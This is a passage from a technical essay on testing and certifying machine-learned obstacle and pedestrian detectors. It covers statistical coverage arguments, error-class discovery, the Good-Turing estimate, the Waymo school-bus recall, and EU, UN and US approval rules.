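(Peleska and colleagues print the first share as 0.1 per cent, but 6 out of 60,000 is 0.01 per cent.) The network made this dangerous error 52 times as often on new pictures as on its training pictures, so the classes found in training gave a very incomplete idea of where it would fail. Both shares are percentages of all pictures, including those without obstacles. Obstacles made up about 31 per cent of the training set, and if they were equally common in the new pictures, the network missed about 1.7 per cent of the obstacles there.

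The trial shows that the classes can be computed for a small network. Checking one new picture took a few hundred milliseconds, and sorting the largest group of 41,377 training pictures took about three hours and 20 minutes. Peleska and colleagues expected acceptable speeds for colour pictures of real obstacles too, but had not yet tried any. The 2024 paper used the same collection of digits.

### How many pictures does it take to reach every class?

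A tester who samples pictures at random finds the common classes quickly but waits a long time for the rare ones. This is the coupon collector's problem, named after someone who buys packets containing one random coupon each to complete a set.

With 100 equally likely classes, the first picture always reaches a new one. When 40 classes are still missing, the next picture has a 40 per cent chance of reaching one of them, so it takes 2.5 pictures on average. The last missing class takes 100 pictures on its own. Adding up all the stages gives

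100 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100) ≈ 519

More than half of these draws go on the last ten classes.

If the classes are not equally likely, the rarest one can dominate the total. Suppose one of the 100 classes accounts for only one picture in 10,000 and the other 99 share the rest equally. The average then rises from 519 to just over 10,000, because the tester spends nearly all the time waiting for that single class. The general formula for classes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on is

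average number of draws = ∫₀^∞ [1 − (1 − e^(−p₁x)) × (1 − e^(−p₂x)) × …] dx

If pictures arrive at random, on average one per unit of time, the expression in square brackets is the probability that at least one class is still missing at time x. The area under the curve of that probability is the average time until every class has appeared.

Peleska and colleagues work through an example with invented figures. They assume ten types of obstacle with at most two on the track at once, which gives 55 combinations. Each combination has three classes of misses and three of false alarms, making 330 rare classes in total. Misses make up 2 per cent of all pictures and false alarms another 2 per cent, so each rare class accounts for about one picture in 8,250. The remaining 96 per cent fall into two large classes of correct answers. On average, it takes 52,617 pictures to get at least one from every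 class.

A test plan needs more pictures than the average, since a batch of average size would reach every class only about 57 per cent of the time. Peleska and colleagues simulated larger batches and found that 90,000 pictures were enough in every trial, though the expected success rate for that size is about 99.4 per cent. In the earlier paper, Gleirscher and colleagues had planned to repeat the draws many times and choose a number of pictures at which nearly all the runs reached every class. The later report makes less use of the coupon-collector formula because simulation is easier.

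Both versions need the probability of each class in real operation, so a collection with the wrong mixture of pictures gives the wrong batch size as well as the wrong error rate.

### From coverage to an error bound

Peleska and colleagues estimate the error by adding the probabilities of all the known classes of misses to the probability that a picture belongs to a class nobody has found yet. To be on the safe side, they assume that every picture in an unknown class is a missed obstacle.

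To get an upper limit, they test several batches and see how much the share of misses varies between them. In the example, there are five batches of 90,000 pictures, the average share of misses is 0.020, and the standard deviation between batches is 0.00025. For 99.9 per cent confidence and five batches, the statistical tables give a multiplier of 7.173:

upper limit = 0.020 + 7.173 × 0.00025 / √5 ≈ 0.021

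This is again a share of all pictures. Half the pictures in the example contain an obstacle, so the limit corresponds to missing about 4.2 per cent of obstacles.

The classes don't make this estimate more precise, because the average is the number of misses divided by the number of pictures, as in ordinary random sampling. Peleska and colleagues calculate that random sampling without classes needs 367,702 pictures for a margin of 0.001 when the error rate is 4 per cent. At the 2 per cent error rate in their example, the same formula gives about 188,000, compared with 450,000 for the five batches.

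They prefer the larger test because they doubt that random sampling alone is convincing. A tester who picks different kinds of obstacle by human judgement can't show that the pictures exercise all the relevant parts of the network. Reaching every computed class at least covers the network's own divisions. The argument is reasonable if the classes follow real differences in how the network works, but the digit trial gives it little support, because almost all the clear-track pictures ended up in one class.

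The method also includes a test for missing classes. Gleirscher and colleagues add an imaginary class with an assumed probability, reduce the other probabilities to compensate, and calculate how many more pictures they would need to find it. If they test that many and find no new class, they conclude, at the chosen confidence level, that the original list is complete.

That conclusion is too strong, because the test only makes it unlikely that they have overlooked a class at least as common as the imaginary one. If 450,000 independent pictures contain no new class, the formula for a record without incidents gives 95 per cent confidence that all unknown classes together make up less than about one picture in 150,000. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 150,000 in a little over four hours.

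Whenever a maker retrains the network, it has to recompute the classes and repeat the tests, though it can reuse the labelled pictures. To avoid unnecessary repetition, both Bremen papers recommend first looking for pairs of very similar pictures that get different verdicts. The method they suggest for finding these pairs uses a coverage criterion, so neuron coverage may still help find errors before the statistical test begins.

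### The hazard rate of a driverless freight train

Even a network that misses 4 per cent of obstacles could be useful if other recognisers catch what it misses. Gleirscher and colleagues design a unit with two channels, each with its own camera and processor. One channel uses a neural network, and the other uses conventional image processing or a differently trained network. The unit reports an obstacle if either channel does, so it misses one only if both channels miss it. If each channel misses 4 per cent of obstacles and their errors are independent, the probability of this is 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016.

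The complete system has three such units. If they disagree, the train makes an emergency stop, so an obstacle goes unnoticed only if all three units miss it. The calculation assumes that an obstacle or a badly degraded picture occurs twice in 24 hours, or one-twelfth of a time per hour:

hazard rate = 1/12 × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

| Design | Undetected events per hour |
|---|---|
| One channel | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
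| One dual-channel unit | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Two units | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Three units | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The limit is 10⁻⁷ per hour, which corresponds to SIL 3. Gleirscher and colleagues consider this strict enough because a freight train hitting an obstacle endangers fewer people than a passenger train hitting one. Two units narrowly miss the limit, and three are below it by a factor of almost 300. The earlier paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵ for a single unit, which the later report corrects to the figure in the table. The result applies only to trains at speeds up to 120 km/h, because nobody had published reliable failure rates for camera-based detection at higher speeds.

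The 4 per cent is assumed from published error rates for image recognition, not measured on a railway. Peleska and colleagues believe that current training methods can't guarantee an error rate below 1 per cent, so the design relies almost entirely on multiplying six fairly high error rates together for its safety.

The multiplication is valid only if the channels fail independently. Separate cameras, processors and power supplies make simultaneous hardware failures unlikely, but two recognisers can still fail on the same picture. Gleirscher and colleagues propose finding the pixels that were essential to each channel's verdict and using a standard statistical test to see whether the two sets are related. If they are, the engineers retrain the network or change its structure. Finding that the sets are unrelated is weaker evidence of independence than it appears, because one channel might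 rely on a person's head and the other on the legs, and both could still miss someone in dark clothing at dusk. To stay within the limit, no more than about one event in 830,000 may defeat all six channels for a shared reason.

The calculation also assumes that engineers can draw independent test pictures from a large, representative collection, which the railways did not yet have. Its third assumption is that stopping the train is safe, which the system relies on when the units disagree or when fog, snow or a sandstorm blinds the cameras.

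### What does a car lack?

A car lacks the safe stop that a freight train has. Railway signalling keeps other trains out of an occupied section of track, so a freight train can stop without another running into it. If a car makes an emergency stop in its lane because two recognisers disagree, the driver behind may hit it.

Such stops could be very frequent. In the invented example, the network raises a false alarm in 4 per cent of pictures of clear track. If all six channels did so independently, at least one would raise a false alarm in 22 per cent of these pictures. Peleska and colleagues assume that the network processes ten pictures a second. Engineers could make the system ignore brief disagreements, but a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres for every second the system waits.

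The pedestrian detector also lacks independent channels. It uses one camera behind the windscreen, so low sun or a dirty lens would affect every network that receives its pictures, even if engineers had trained those networks differently. A robotaxi with radar and lidar comes closer to the railway design because those sensors don't depend on daylight.

Carmakers could collect test pictures more easily than railways, since they have millions of vehicles to do it with. But a car goes to many more kinds of places than a train on a known line. Gleirscher and colleagues warn that results from roads can't be transferred directly to railways, because trains need to detect obstacles at different distances and work out whether an object is on their own track. Results from railways can't be transferred directly to roads for the same reasons.

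A car also meets people far more often than a freight train meets obstacles. If a car had to detect 60 pedestrians an hour in a city, the formula would give 60 × 0.0016³, or about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, even with six fully independent channels. That is above the limit for the freight train, although most missed pedestrians would stay on the pavement, unharmed.

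## Can the errors be grouped, and can one tell when all groups have been found?

The classes described so far group inputs by weather or by the network's own output. A team can instead group the detector's errors. It runs the detector on labelled recordings, collects the missed pedestrians and false alarms, and sorts them into error classes, each with a shared cause or pattern, such as missed pedestrians in low sun.

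Grouping errors saves a lot of work if the errors in each group share a cause. If one weakness in the network explains 50 out of 1,000 misses, a single repair should correct all 50, and the team can check it on a few new pictures of the same kind. The repair should also prevent unrecorded misses with the same cause. If the 50 misses look alike but have different causes, the repair may correct only ten of them.

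*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) uses the vocabulary of ISO 21448 to separate two parts of a cause. An insufficiency is a weakness in the trained model, which may come from limited training data. A triggering condition is something in the input that exposes the weakness. Low sun is a triggering condition, and two misses in low sun could come from different insufficiencies. One pedestrian might be a dark silhouette, which the network handles badly, while the other wears a kind of coat absent from the training pictures. Engineers can see the sun in both pictures but can only infer the weakness, so most error classes describe triggering conditions.

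### Sorting by hand

The simplest method is to look through an unsorted sample of errors and think of explanations. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) uses this as the baseline for judging programs that sort errors automatically.

Other tools leave the judgement to people but help them search. In a trial of one such tool, *VISLIX* (2025), experts examined a car detector to write a validation report. The tool identified 13 groups of pictures. In one group the errors occurred mainly at an airport, and the group with the most missed cars showed streets where cars overlapped.

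One expert noticed snow in some pictures and wondered whether it affected the detector. The expert searched for cars in snow and adjusted the limits of the search until the group included five false detections and eight missed cars. Only 38 per cent of the detections in this group were right, and the detector found only 27 per cent of the cars. These percentages imply three correct detections and 11 real cars. With eight of 11 cars missed, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39 to 94 per cent, and that range doesn't allow for the expert having chosen the limits while looking at the errors. The result is a good reason to collect more pictures of snow, but it doesn't establish that snow caused the errors.

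### Programs that search for weak spots

Researchers call an automatically found group an "error slice". It is a set of inputs that have something in common and on which the model does worse than average by more than a chosen margin. Unlike an error class, a slice also includes inputs that the model gets right.

Many of these programs turn each picture into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures have similar lists, and then look for clusters with many errors. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, link each picture to its nearest neighbours and choose the set of pictures with the highest value of

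total error in the set + λ × number of links within the set

The factor λ determines how much similarity counts compared with error. Engineers fix the size of the set beforehand. To find a second slice, they remove the first one from the data and run the program again.

To measure how well such a program works, researchers need errors whose grouping they already know. Few public datasets come with that information, so *Domino* (2022) proposed testing programs on large collections of models with known weak groups. The usual score is precision@10. It takes the ten pictures that the program considers most typical of a slice and gives the share that really belong to the known group. Yu and colleagues compared their program with three older ones on 886 such tests:

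| Program | Misleading associations | Rare groups | Mislabelled pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| Yu and colleagues | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

A model can learn a misleading association, such as one between blond hair and women, and therefore make mistakes on blond men. Even with the best program for grouping errors, about four or five of the ten most typical pictures came from outside the known group.

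Yu and colleagues also tried their program on a pedestrian detector trained with BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes. The detector's average precision, a score that falls with both misses and false alarms, was 71.4 per cent for pedestrians overall and 53.8 per cent in the slice that the program found. The pictures sampled from this slice were all taken at night. Pictures chosen only for their large errors showed hardly any common pattern, so the links between similar pictures helped.

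But a maker would test a pedestrian detector at night anyway. "Night" is also too broad a cause for engineers to fix, because which pedestrians the detector misses still depends on clothing, posture and the background.

### Describing errors in sentences

Some detection errors depend on how two objects are placed, which a cluster of similar pictures may not capture. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, describes possible error classes in ordinary language, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person".

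Some of the sentences come from a language model, which lists conditions that are likely to make the task difficult, and others come from the pictures themselves. A second model, which can interpret pictures, then scores each object from 0 to 1 for how well a sentence fits it. If the sentence describes a real weakness, errors should become more common as the score rises, and the program keeps only sentences that pass this test. It rejected "very distant cars" because the errors showed no consistent trend. The test was inconclusive for cars mostly hidden by trees because there were too few examples.

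The program reached a precision@10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for *HiBug2* (2025), which searches for combinations of tags such as "bicycle" and "occluded". It did better on missed objects (0.79) than on false detections (0.64). Its 102 sentences covered 90 per cent of the known error groups. HiBug2 needed 3,666 tag combinations to cover 71 per cent. (A language model judged whether each description matched a known group.)

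The 90 per cent is a share of known groups, so it is little evidence about unknown ones. To build the benchmark, three researchers studied the errors of several models on about 12,000 pictures and defined 21 groups for object detection. Zhang and colleagues replaced any error outside these groups with the correct answer. The benchmark therefore contains no errors of an unknown kind, so a program can't raise its score by finding one.

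Most of the program's success also came from the language model's existing knowledge. Precision@10 was 0.62 with only the language model's own suggestions and 0.21 with only the descriptions drawn from the pictures. A language model will readily suggest darkness and occlusion, but it is less likely to suggest a cause nobody has written about. Zhang and colleagues accept that their list may be incomplete and that statistics may not reveal failures with few examples. HiBug2 has a step that predicts error slices that haven't appeared yet, but since it works with tags, it presumably predicts new combinations of tags already on its list.

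### Does one repair cover the class?

Zhang and colleagues tested a way to fix a detector's errors on partly hidden bicycles. They retrained the detector once on all the training pictures with bicycles and once with extra weight on pictures that matched the error class.

| Detector | Average precision for bicycles | Average recall for bicycles |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 27.2% | 39.3% |
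| Retrained on all bicycle pictures | 28.6% | 41.1% |
| Retrained with extra weight on the error class | 33.6% | 47.1% |

Knowing the class made retraining over four times as effective by the first measure. But the scores cover all bicycles, so they don't show how many partly hidden ones the detector still misses. Retraining usually only makes an error less likely, whereas correcting a wrong comparison in ordinary code removes every error it caused.

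### Waymo and the stopped school buses

A class of errors can also turn out to have several causes. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo's taxis began stopping for such buses but driving on too early.

According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the error arose when a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software had long included a feature to keep the taxis from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, the software sometimes classified a taxi waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the taxi moved off.

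Waymo's fleet had passed 100 million miles in July, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), but those miles could not have revealed a behaviour that appeared only with the new release. Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September, and the first known case happened on 22 September. At about two million miles a week, the fleet had driven only a few million miles with the new software by then. In October, engineers investigating an increase in such events found the cause. Waymo installed a correction in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

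Sorting by cause had worked well up to this point, as the engineers had connected separate events, traced them to one feature and changed it everywhere. But taxis continued to pass stopped buses. By January 2026, Austin's school district had documented 23 violations, some of them after the update, according to Education Week (2026).

The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate federal agency, describes one of the later cases in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, a taxi in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote human assistant a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past the extended stop arms. The preliminary account doesn't give a probable cause, but the taxi moved off after a person gave a wrong answer, an error the November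 correction wasn't designed to prevent.

If a team files both events under "passes a stopped school bus", that class has at least two causes. Atlanta's schools have counted nine violations since May 2025, and some of these may have had yet another cause. Any that happened before the August release must have had a different cause from the one Waymo corrected.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo reported the correction complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo said that it had improved how its vehicles behave around school buses and had received no citations since March. NHTSA also wants to identify the causes of the later incidents, as Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still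 running school bus stop signs* reports.

### Unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether they are hazardous and whether the maker knows about them. The maker tries to make the known hazardous scenarios safe and to discover as many unknown hazardous ones as possible. Scenarios with stopped school buses, for example, went from unknown to known in autumn 2025. Some unknown hazardous scenarios will always remain, so the maker has to argue that the risk from them is small enough.

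Burton writes the condition for an acceptably safe component as a fraction:

probability of inputs within the stated conditions that the component handles acceptably / probability of all inputs within the stated conditions ≥ acceptance criterion

The maker doesn't need a complete list of scenarios to meet this condition, because an unknown scenario can be too rare to matter. But the condition requires knowing the probability of every input in real use. Burton doubts that anyone can fully describe those probabilities for automated driving, so a measured failure rate is only an approximation.

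Burton recommends test inputs that represent real driving and are also likely to reveal failures, for example by covering equivalence classes and unusual cases. Hamlet and Taylor separated these two purposes, and one set of tests can hardly serve both. Engineers need one set for finding errors and another, drawn from ordinary driving, for estimating how many kinds of error remain.

### The Good-Turing estimate

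The second collection allows a simple estimate of how likely the next error is to be of a new kind. The mathematician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Biologists face the same question when they catch animals and want to know how likely the next one is to belong to a species they haven't seen.

Suppose a team has recorded 1,000 errors and sorted them into classes, and 40 of the classes contain only one error each. The team can take each error in turn and pretend that it was the last to arrive. It would have been new at that point only if no other error belonged to its class. This is true of 40 errors out of 1,000, so the chance that the next error is new is about 4 per cent:

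chance of a new class ≈ number of classes seen exactly once / number of errors

If a class accounts for a share p of all errors, it appears exactly once among n errors with probability n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n gives p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, the probability that the last error belongs to this class and none of the earlier ones did. Adding this up over all classes, seen and unseen, gives the probability that the last error belonged to a new class.

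The estimate measures the total probability of the missing failure classes. The team doesn't have to know what those classes are, how many there are, or how often each occurs, so the estimate is well suited to failure modes that can't all be listed.

If the detector makes one error in 10,000 hours, the team needs about ten million hours to collect 1,000 of them. Errors of new classes then arrive at a rate of

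0.04 × 10⁻⁴ = 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

This is 400 times the ISO 26262 limit of 10⁻⁸ for ASIL B and C. Even if the team repaired every known class perfectly and introduced no new errors, the total error rate would fall only by a factor of 25. The function could still meet the limit if its other safeguards dealt with all but one in 400 of the errors not yet seen, but the team can't test the safeguards on those errors.

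The 4 per cent estimate is uncertain. If another 20 classes appeared exactly twice, the usual approximation gives 95 per cent limits of 2.3 and 5.7 per cent, and even the lower limit is 230 times too high.

To get a firmer upper limit, the team can close its list of classes and collect a second, independent record with the same software. The formula for an incident-free record then applies to errors outside the listed classes. If none occurs in 300 million hours, the rate of such errors is below 10⁻⁸ per hour with 95 per cent confidence. A million cars would accumulate those hours in about nine months. A proven-in-use argument at the same confidence level needs the same number of hours, so sorting the errors doesn't shorten the record. Sorting does allow the record to contain errors of known classes, if the maker can deal with them without retraining, for instance by keeping the car away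 from certain roads.

### How the estimate can go wrong

The result depends on how finely the team divides the errors. If it treats every error as unique, the estimate is 100 per cent. If it uses only broad classes such as "night" and "rain", there may be no class with a single member, and the estimate falls to zero. Automatic grouping can have the same effect. *CB-SLICE* (2026) selects the number of slices for several programs from a range of 2 to 20. A team that sorted its 1,000 errors into at most 20 classes could not have 40 classes with a single member.

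The school bus cases show why the team needs to sort errors by cause. The remote assistant's wrong answer would only add one more member to a class called "passes a stopped school bus", but sorting by cause puts it in a new class, which raises the estimate.

The errors also have to be independent. If the team counts every picture in which the detector misses the same woman, that class of error may have 20 members after a single encounter and no longer look rare. Counting encounters instead avoids this, but errors from ten encounters on the same foggy evening may still share a cause and so not be independent.

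The record must also come from the same mix of situations as future driving. A record that covers only the summer holidays would contain few school buses, so it would provide little evidence of how the software behaves around them. The count also omits errors that nobody notices.

Finally, the estimate applies to only one version of the software. An estimate from Waymo's driving in early summer would have described the software before the August release. After each new version, the maker has to collect a new sample before it can estimate the rate of new kinds of error.

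### Has the maker tested every scenario?

Many test programmes rely on a list of scenario types, such as a car cutting in from the next lane, and a safety argument needs some reason to think that the list is complete. In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (2019), Hauer and colleagues treat the types as coupons in the coupon collector's problem and calculate how much recorded driving a maker needs for a given confidence that every type has appeared.

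This gives the maker a rule for when to stop collecting, but the hours required again depend largely on the rarest type. If a type occurs once in 100 million hours, the maker needs 300 million hours for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. The Good-Turing estimate is less demanding because it allows many types to remain unseen if their combined probability is small.

A complete list of scenario types would also not be a complete list of errors. The maker might have recorded thousands of cars cutting in without recording the combination of paint and background that makes the network miss such a car.

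### Koopman's heavy tail

Developers usually improve a car by driving it until something goes wrong, fixing the cause and driving again. The safety researcher Philip Koopman argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that this may never make a car safe enough. If surprises come from a huge number of causes, each extremely rare, removing them one at a time hardly changes how often the car meets a surprise.

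An example shows how much depends on the number of causes. It uses the rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ new errors per hour from the calculation above and assumes that the maker repairs each cause perfectly as soon as it appears.

| | 40 causes, each once in 10 million hours | 4,000 causes, each once in a billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of new errors at the start | 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour | 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour |
| Causes repaired in the next 10 million hours | about 25 | about 40 |
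| Rate after those repairs | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour | 3.96 × 10⁻⁶ per hour |
| Driving needed to reach 10⁻⁸ per hour | 60 million hours | 6 billion hours |

With 4,000 causes, the engineers make more repairs in the first ten million hours than they would with 40, but the rate falls by only 1 per cent. A million cars would need about two months of driving to reach the target with 40 causes, and 15 years with 4,000. A long list of completed repairs is therefore no evidence that the car is nearly safe.

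A heavy tail contains both common and rare causes. Suppose there are ten causes that each appear once in ten million hours, 100 that each appear once in 100 million and 1,000 that each appear once in a billion. Each group adds the same amount to the total rate, but the maker has to drive ten times as long to clear each successive group.

Koopman describes a possible problem, and the error record can help show whether it is occurring. In the example with 40 causes, about ten of the 25 that appear in the next ten million hours would appear more than once if the maker did not repair them, whereas with 4,000 causes hardly any would. If nearly every error is still the first of its kind after a long period of driving, the tail is probably heavy.

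The argument also assumes that each repair removes one cause of error. Training on a wider range of pictures might remove many rare causes at once, including some that nobody has seen. This is an advantage of learned components over programmed rules, but the maker can't assume it has happened and has to measure the rate of new errors again with the new version.

Koopman concluded that a car needs some way to recognise when it faces a surprise and to stay safe. Sahu and Carlan give a similar role to a runtime monitor, which checks each input and blocks the component's output if the input is too unfamiliar. They suggest using the errors that still get past the monitor as a measure of the remaining risk. If the monitor blocks a pedestrian detector's output, the car has no camera detection and must slow down or rely on another sensor.

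## What do standards and approval authorities accept today?

A service record, a set of test classes and a runtime monitor each deal with part of the risk from a learned component. To sell the car, its maker has to combine them into a safety case and defend it to an assessor who applies a standard or an authority that applies the law. Both will consider field data and class-based tests, but mostly as parts of a larger argument.

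### What do the standards ask for?

ISO 26262 comes closest to a standard for assessing a component on its own. Salako and Muhammad point out that it requires evidence for each software component, including safety requirements, unit verification and tests of the embedded software. The 2018 edition, which allows proven-in-use credit under clause 14, still applies while ISO prepares a third edition. A pedestrian detector is hard to assess under the normal process because it lacks a full specification, and under clause 14 because manufacturers keep retraining it.

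ISO 21448 covers emergency-intervention functions as well as automated driving, so it applies to the pedestrian detector. The maker sets a numerical acceptance criterion for each hazard and has to show that the remaining risk meets it. The maker also has to justify each criterion, because ISO 21448 has no table of permitted rates like the one in clause 14. Scenario classes help to organise the known hazards. The maker's duties continue after the car is sold.

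ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to artificial intelligence. But it doesn't define how a learned system can reach an ASIL, according to *Safety Integrity of Machine Learning in Automotive Software* (2025), an article from CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company. So a manufacturer could follow the document and still have no agreed way to claim ASIL B for a detector.

Two CARIAD engineers, Emil Gracić and Gregor Pawelke, propose a way to fill this gap. They add three phases to development (data preparation, model training and deployment) and define properties such as robustness and interpretability for the output of each phase. They then rate test methods by how well each one establishes these properties, and assign a higher ASIL to more effective methods. The ratings follow IEC 61508, which assigns a degree of rigour to each test method.

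The proposal keeps the older principle that sufficiently rigorous work leaves an acceptable risk. Engineers have decades of experience with the methods for ordinary code but much less with those for neural networks, and some of the experience with networks, such as that with neuron coverage, is discouraging. CARIAD quotes a Volkswagen developer who found gaps in a model's data this way, which is useful, but gives no figures on whether higher-rated models miss fewer objects.

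ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, focuses on the safety case. According to the National Academies, developers use it to document design decisions, risk assessments and test procedures, and to support every claim with evidence and reasoning. A manufacturer could include a service record or a set of equivalence-class tests in a safety case, but would have to explain why it supports the claim.

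Two documents from 2024 cover related subjects, but neither amends clause 14, so a maker who wants proven-in-use credit for a network under that clause still has to freeze the network and collect the hours. ISO/PAS 8926 deals with the reuse of existing software, and ISO/IEC TR 5469 with artificial intelligence in functional safety. ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report, which gives information and sets no requirements, so a maker can't claim credit under it for any component.

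### The EU approves whole driving systems

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* applies to fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, drive a fixed route, or park themselves. The approval authority approves a vehicle type with regard to its automated driving system, the hardware and software that together do all the driving. The regulation provides no separate approval for a detector inside that system. It affects detector suppliers only indirectly, because the vehicle manufacturer must ensure that its suppliers' safety management meets most of the requirements that apply to the manufacturer's own.

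In the five-part assessment, the authority considers the relevant traffic scenarios, assesses the safety concept and the maker's safety management, tests the vehicle, judges whether the simulations are credible, and checks how the maker will report on vehicles in service. The aim is that the system should not increase risk compared with manual driving in similar services and situations. Hazards from missed detections count even if nothing is broken, so a missed pedestrian is indisputably a safety matter for these vehicles.

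The maker has to meet this aim for traffic as a whole and also for each safety-relevant scenario. The second requirement prevents a maker from offsetting poor performance at pedestrian crossings with excellent performance on empty roads. The maker therefore also needs evidence for each class of situation, which total mileage can't provide.

The European Commission suggests an overall criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. Manufacturers may use other measures if they can justify them. To demonstrate this rate by driving alone, a fleet would need 12 million hours without a death, even at the 70 per cent confidence level used in ISO 26262. That is slightly more than Waymo's whole driverless record up to June 2026. A new type of vehicle has no service record, so its first approval has to rest on other evidence.

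### How do the EU rules classify pedestrians?

The regulation contains precise requirements for pedestrians. In towns and on rural roads, the vehicle must avoid hitting a person who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h, at vehicle speeds up to 60 km/h. If something hides the person at first, the vehicle must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. For road users who move into the vehicle's path, it must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is at least

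t = v / (2β) + ρ + τ / 2

Here v is the approach speed, β the maximum braking (6 m/s² for most vehicles), ρ the 0.1 seconds allowed to start emergency braking, and τ the 0.3 seconds needed to reach full braking. At 60 km/h (16.7 metres per second), braking accounts for 1.39 seconds and the delays for 0.25, a total of 1.64 seconds or about 27 metres. The rule applies only if the road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. A detector that processes ten pictures a second can process about seven in that time, and one more in the 0.1 seconds allowed to start braking. The vehicle must meet this requirement in all environmental conditions.

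These numbers give testers clear boundaries, much like those of the speed limiter. But they reflect what the brakes can do, while the detector's errors also depend on clothing, posture and background. The regulation's example of deriving scenarios lists only three situations for pedestrians: crossing at a crosswalk, crossing elsewhere, and walking on the pavement or the side of the road. The maker has to add conditions that could make these situations critical, such as low sun that dazzles the cameras, and should not limit itself to values already in its databases.

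The maker must also generate scenarios for other "reasonably foreseeable" critical situations. This wording avoids requiring a complete list, which would be impossible, but the authority then has to judge what the maker should have foreseen. Most engineers would expect rain at night. Someone in a white coat against snow is less obvious, and perhaps no one could foresee a pattern that affects only the network.

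The manufacturer can use simulation for situations that are hard to stage, provided it shows how uncertain the results are and that they match physical tests. Simulation can't replace the required physical tests. The authority may set minimum thresholds for test coverage for the overall assessment, but the regulation doesn't specify which coverage measures to use.

### What do the EU rules do with field data?

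The maker must report critical occurrences, such as a collision that injures someone, without delay. It must also send the authority a yearly report showing that performance on the road is consistent with the assessment before approval. Unlike a proven-in-use argument, which replaces other evidence with the service record, the yearly report uses the record to check that evidence.

The regulation meets two of the statistical conditions fairly well. Makers report occurrences per hour or per kilometre, which gives a measure of exposure. The vehicle stores the software version with each recorded event, so analysts can separate the data by version. If a new version changes how a unit works in a way that matters for approval, its identification must change too. Makers must also notify the authority of sensor changes, which then need further assessment.

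The required data are less helpful for finding missed pedestrians. The vehicle has to record events such as emergency manoeuvres, collisions and system failures, but not every output of the detector. The European Commission recommends storage for 2,500 time stamps, which should last six months. A detector that logged ten decisions a second would fill this storage in just over four minutes, so a manufacturer that wants to measure the detector's miss rate has to keep a much larger log.

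Makers also have to report newly identified safety-relevant scenarios, including ones nobody anticipated. Over several years, these reports could help an authority judge whether unanticipated scenarios are becoming rarer, provided makers sort them by cause.

### The new UN rules and American self-certification

In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, including a shared method for validating vehicles, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The forum added the same rules to two agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, which includes the EU and Japan, a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The 1998 agreement, which includes the United States and China, has no such mutual recognition. A UN official expected the rules to enter into force in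 January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the draft shortly before its adoption. The manufacturer must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, using a safety case, an audited safety management system, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. Regulators check whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions, and the manufacturer must continue to monitor and report after deployment.

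American carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles comply with federal safety standards, and the regulator, NHTSA, can investigate and order recalls afterwards. In May 2026 there was no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving. In its *Notice and Request for Comment*, NHTSA sought opinions on the UN draft, including how it might relate to future American rules.

| | EU regulation | UN regulation | United States |
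|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides before sale | Approval authority | Approval authority, whose decision other members accept | The maker |
| Required safety | No more risk than comparable manual driving | At least as safe as a competent and careful driver | No federal rule specific to automated driving |
| Role of scenario classes | Listed scenarios, plus foreseeable others | Regulator audits the maker's choice | The maker decides |
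| Role of field data | Yearly and urgent reports | Monitoring and reports of significant events | Crash reports, investigations and recalls |
| Separate approval for a detector | No | No | No |

A pedestrian detector in an ordinary car with emergency braking falls under separate rules for driver assistance, not these rules for automated driving, because a human is still driving. A maker that put the same detector into a robotaxi for sale in Europe would need a safety case for the whole driving system.

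### What does an approval certify?

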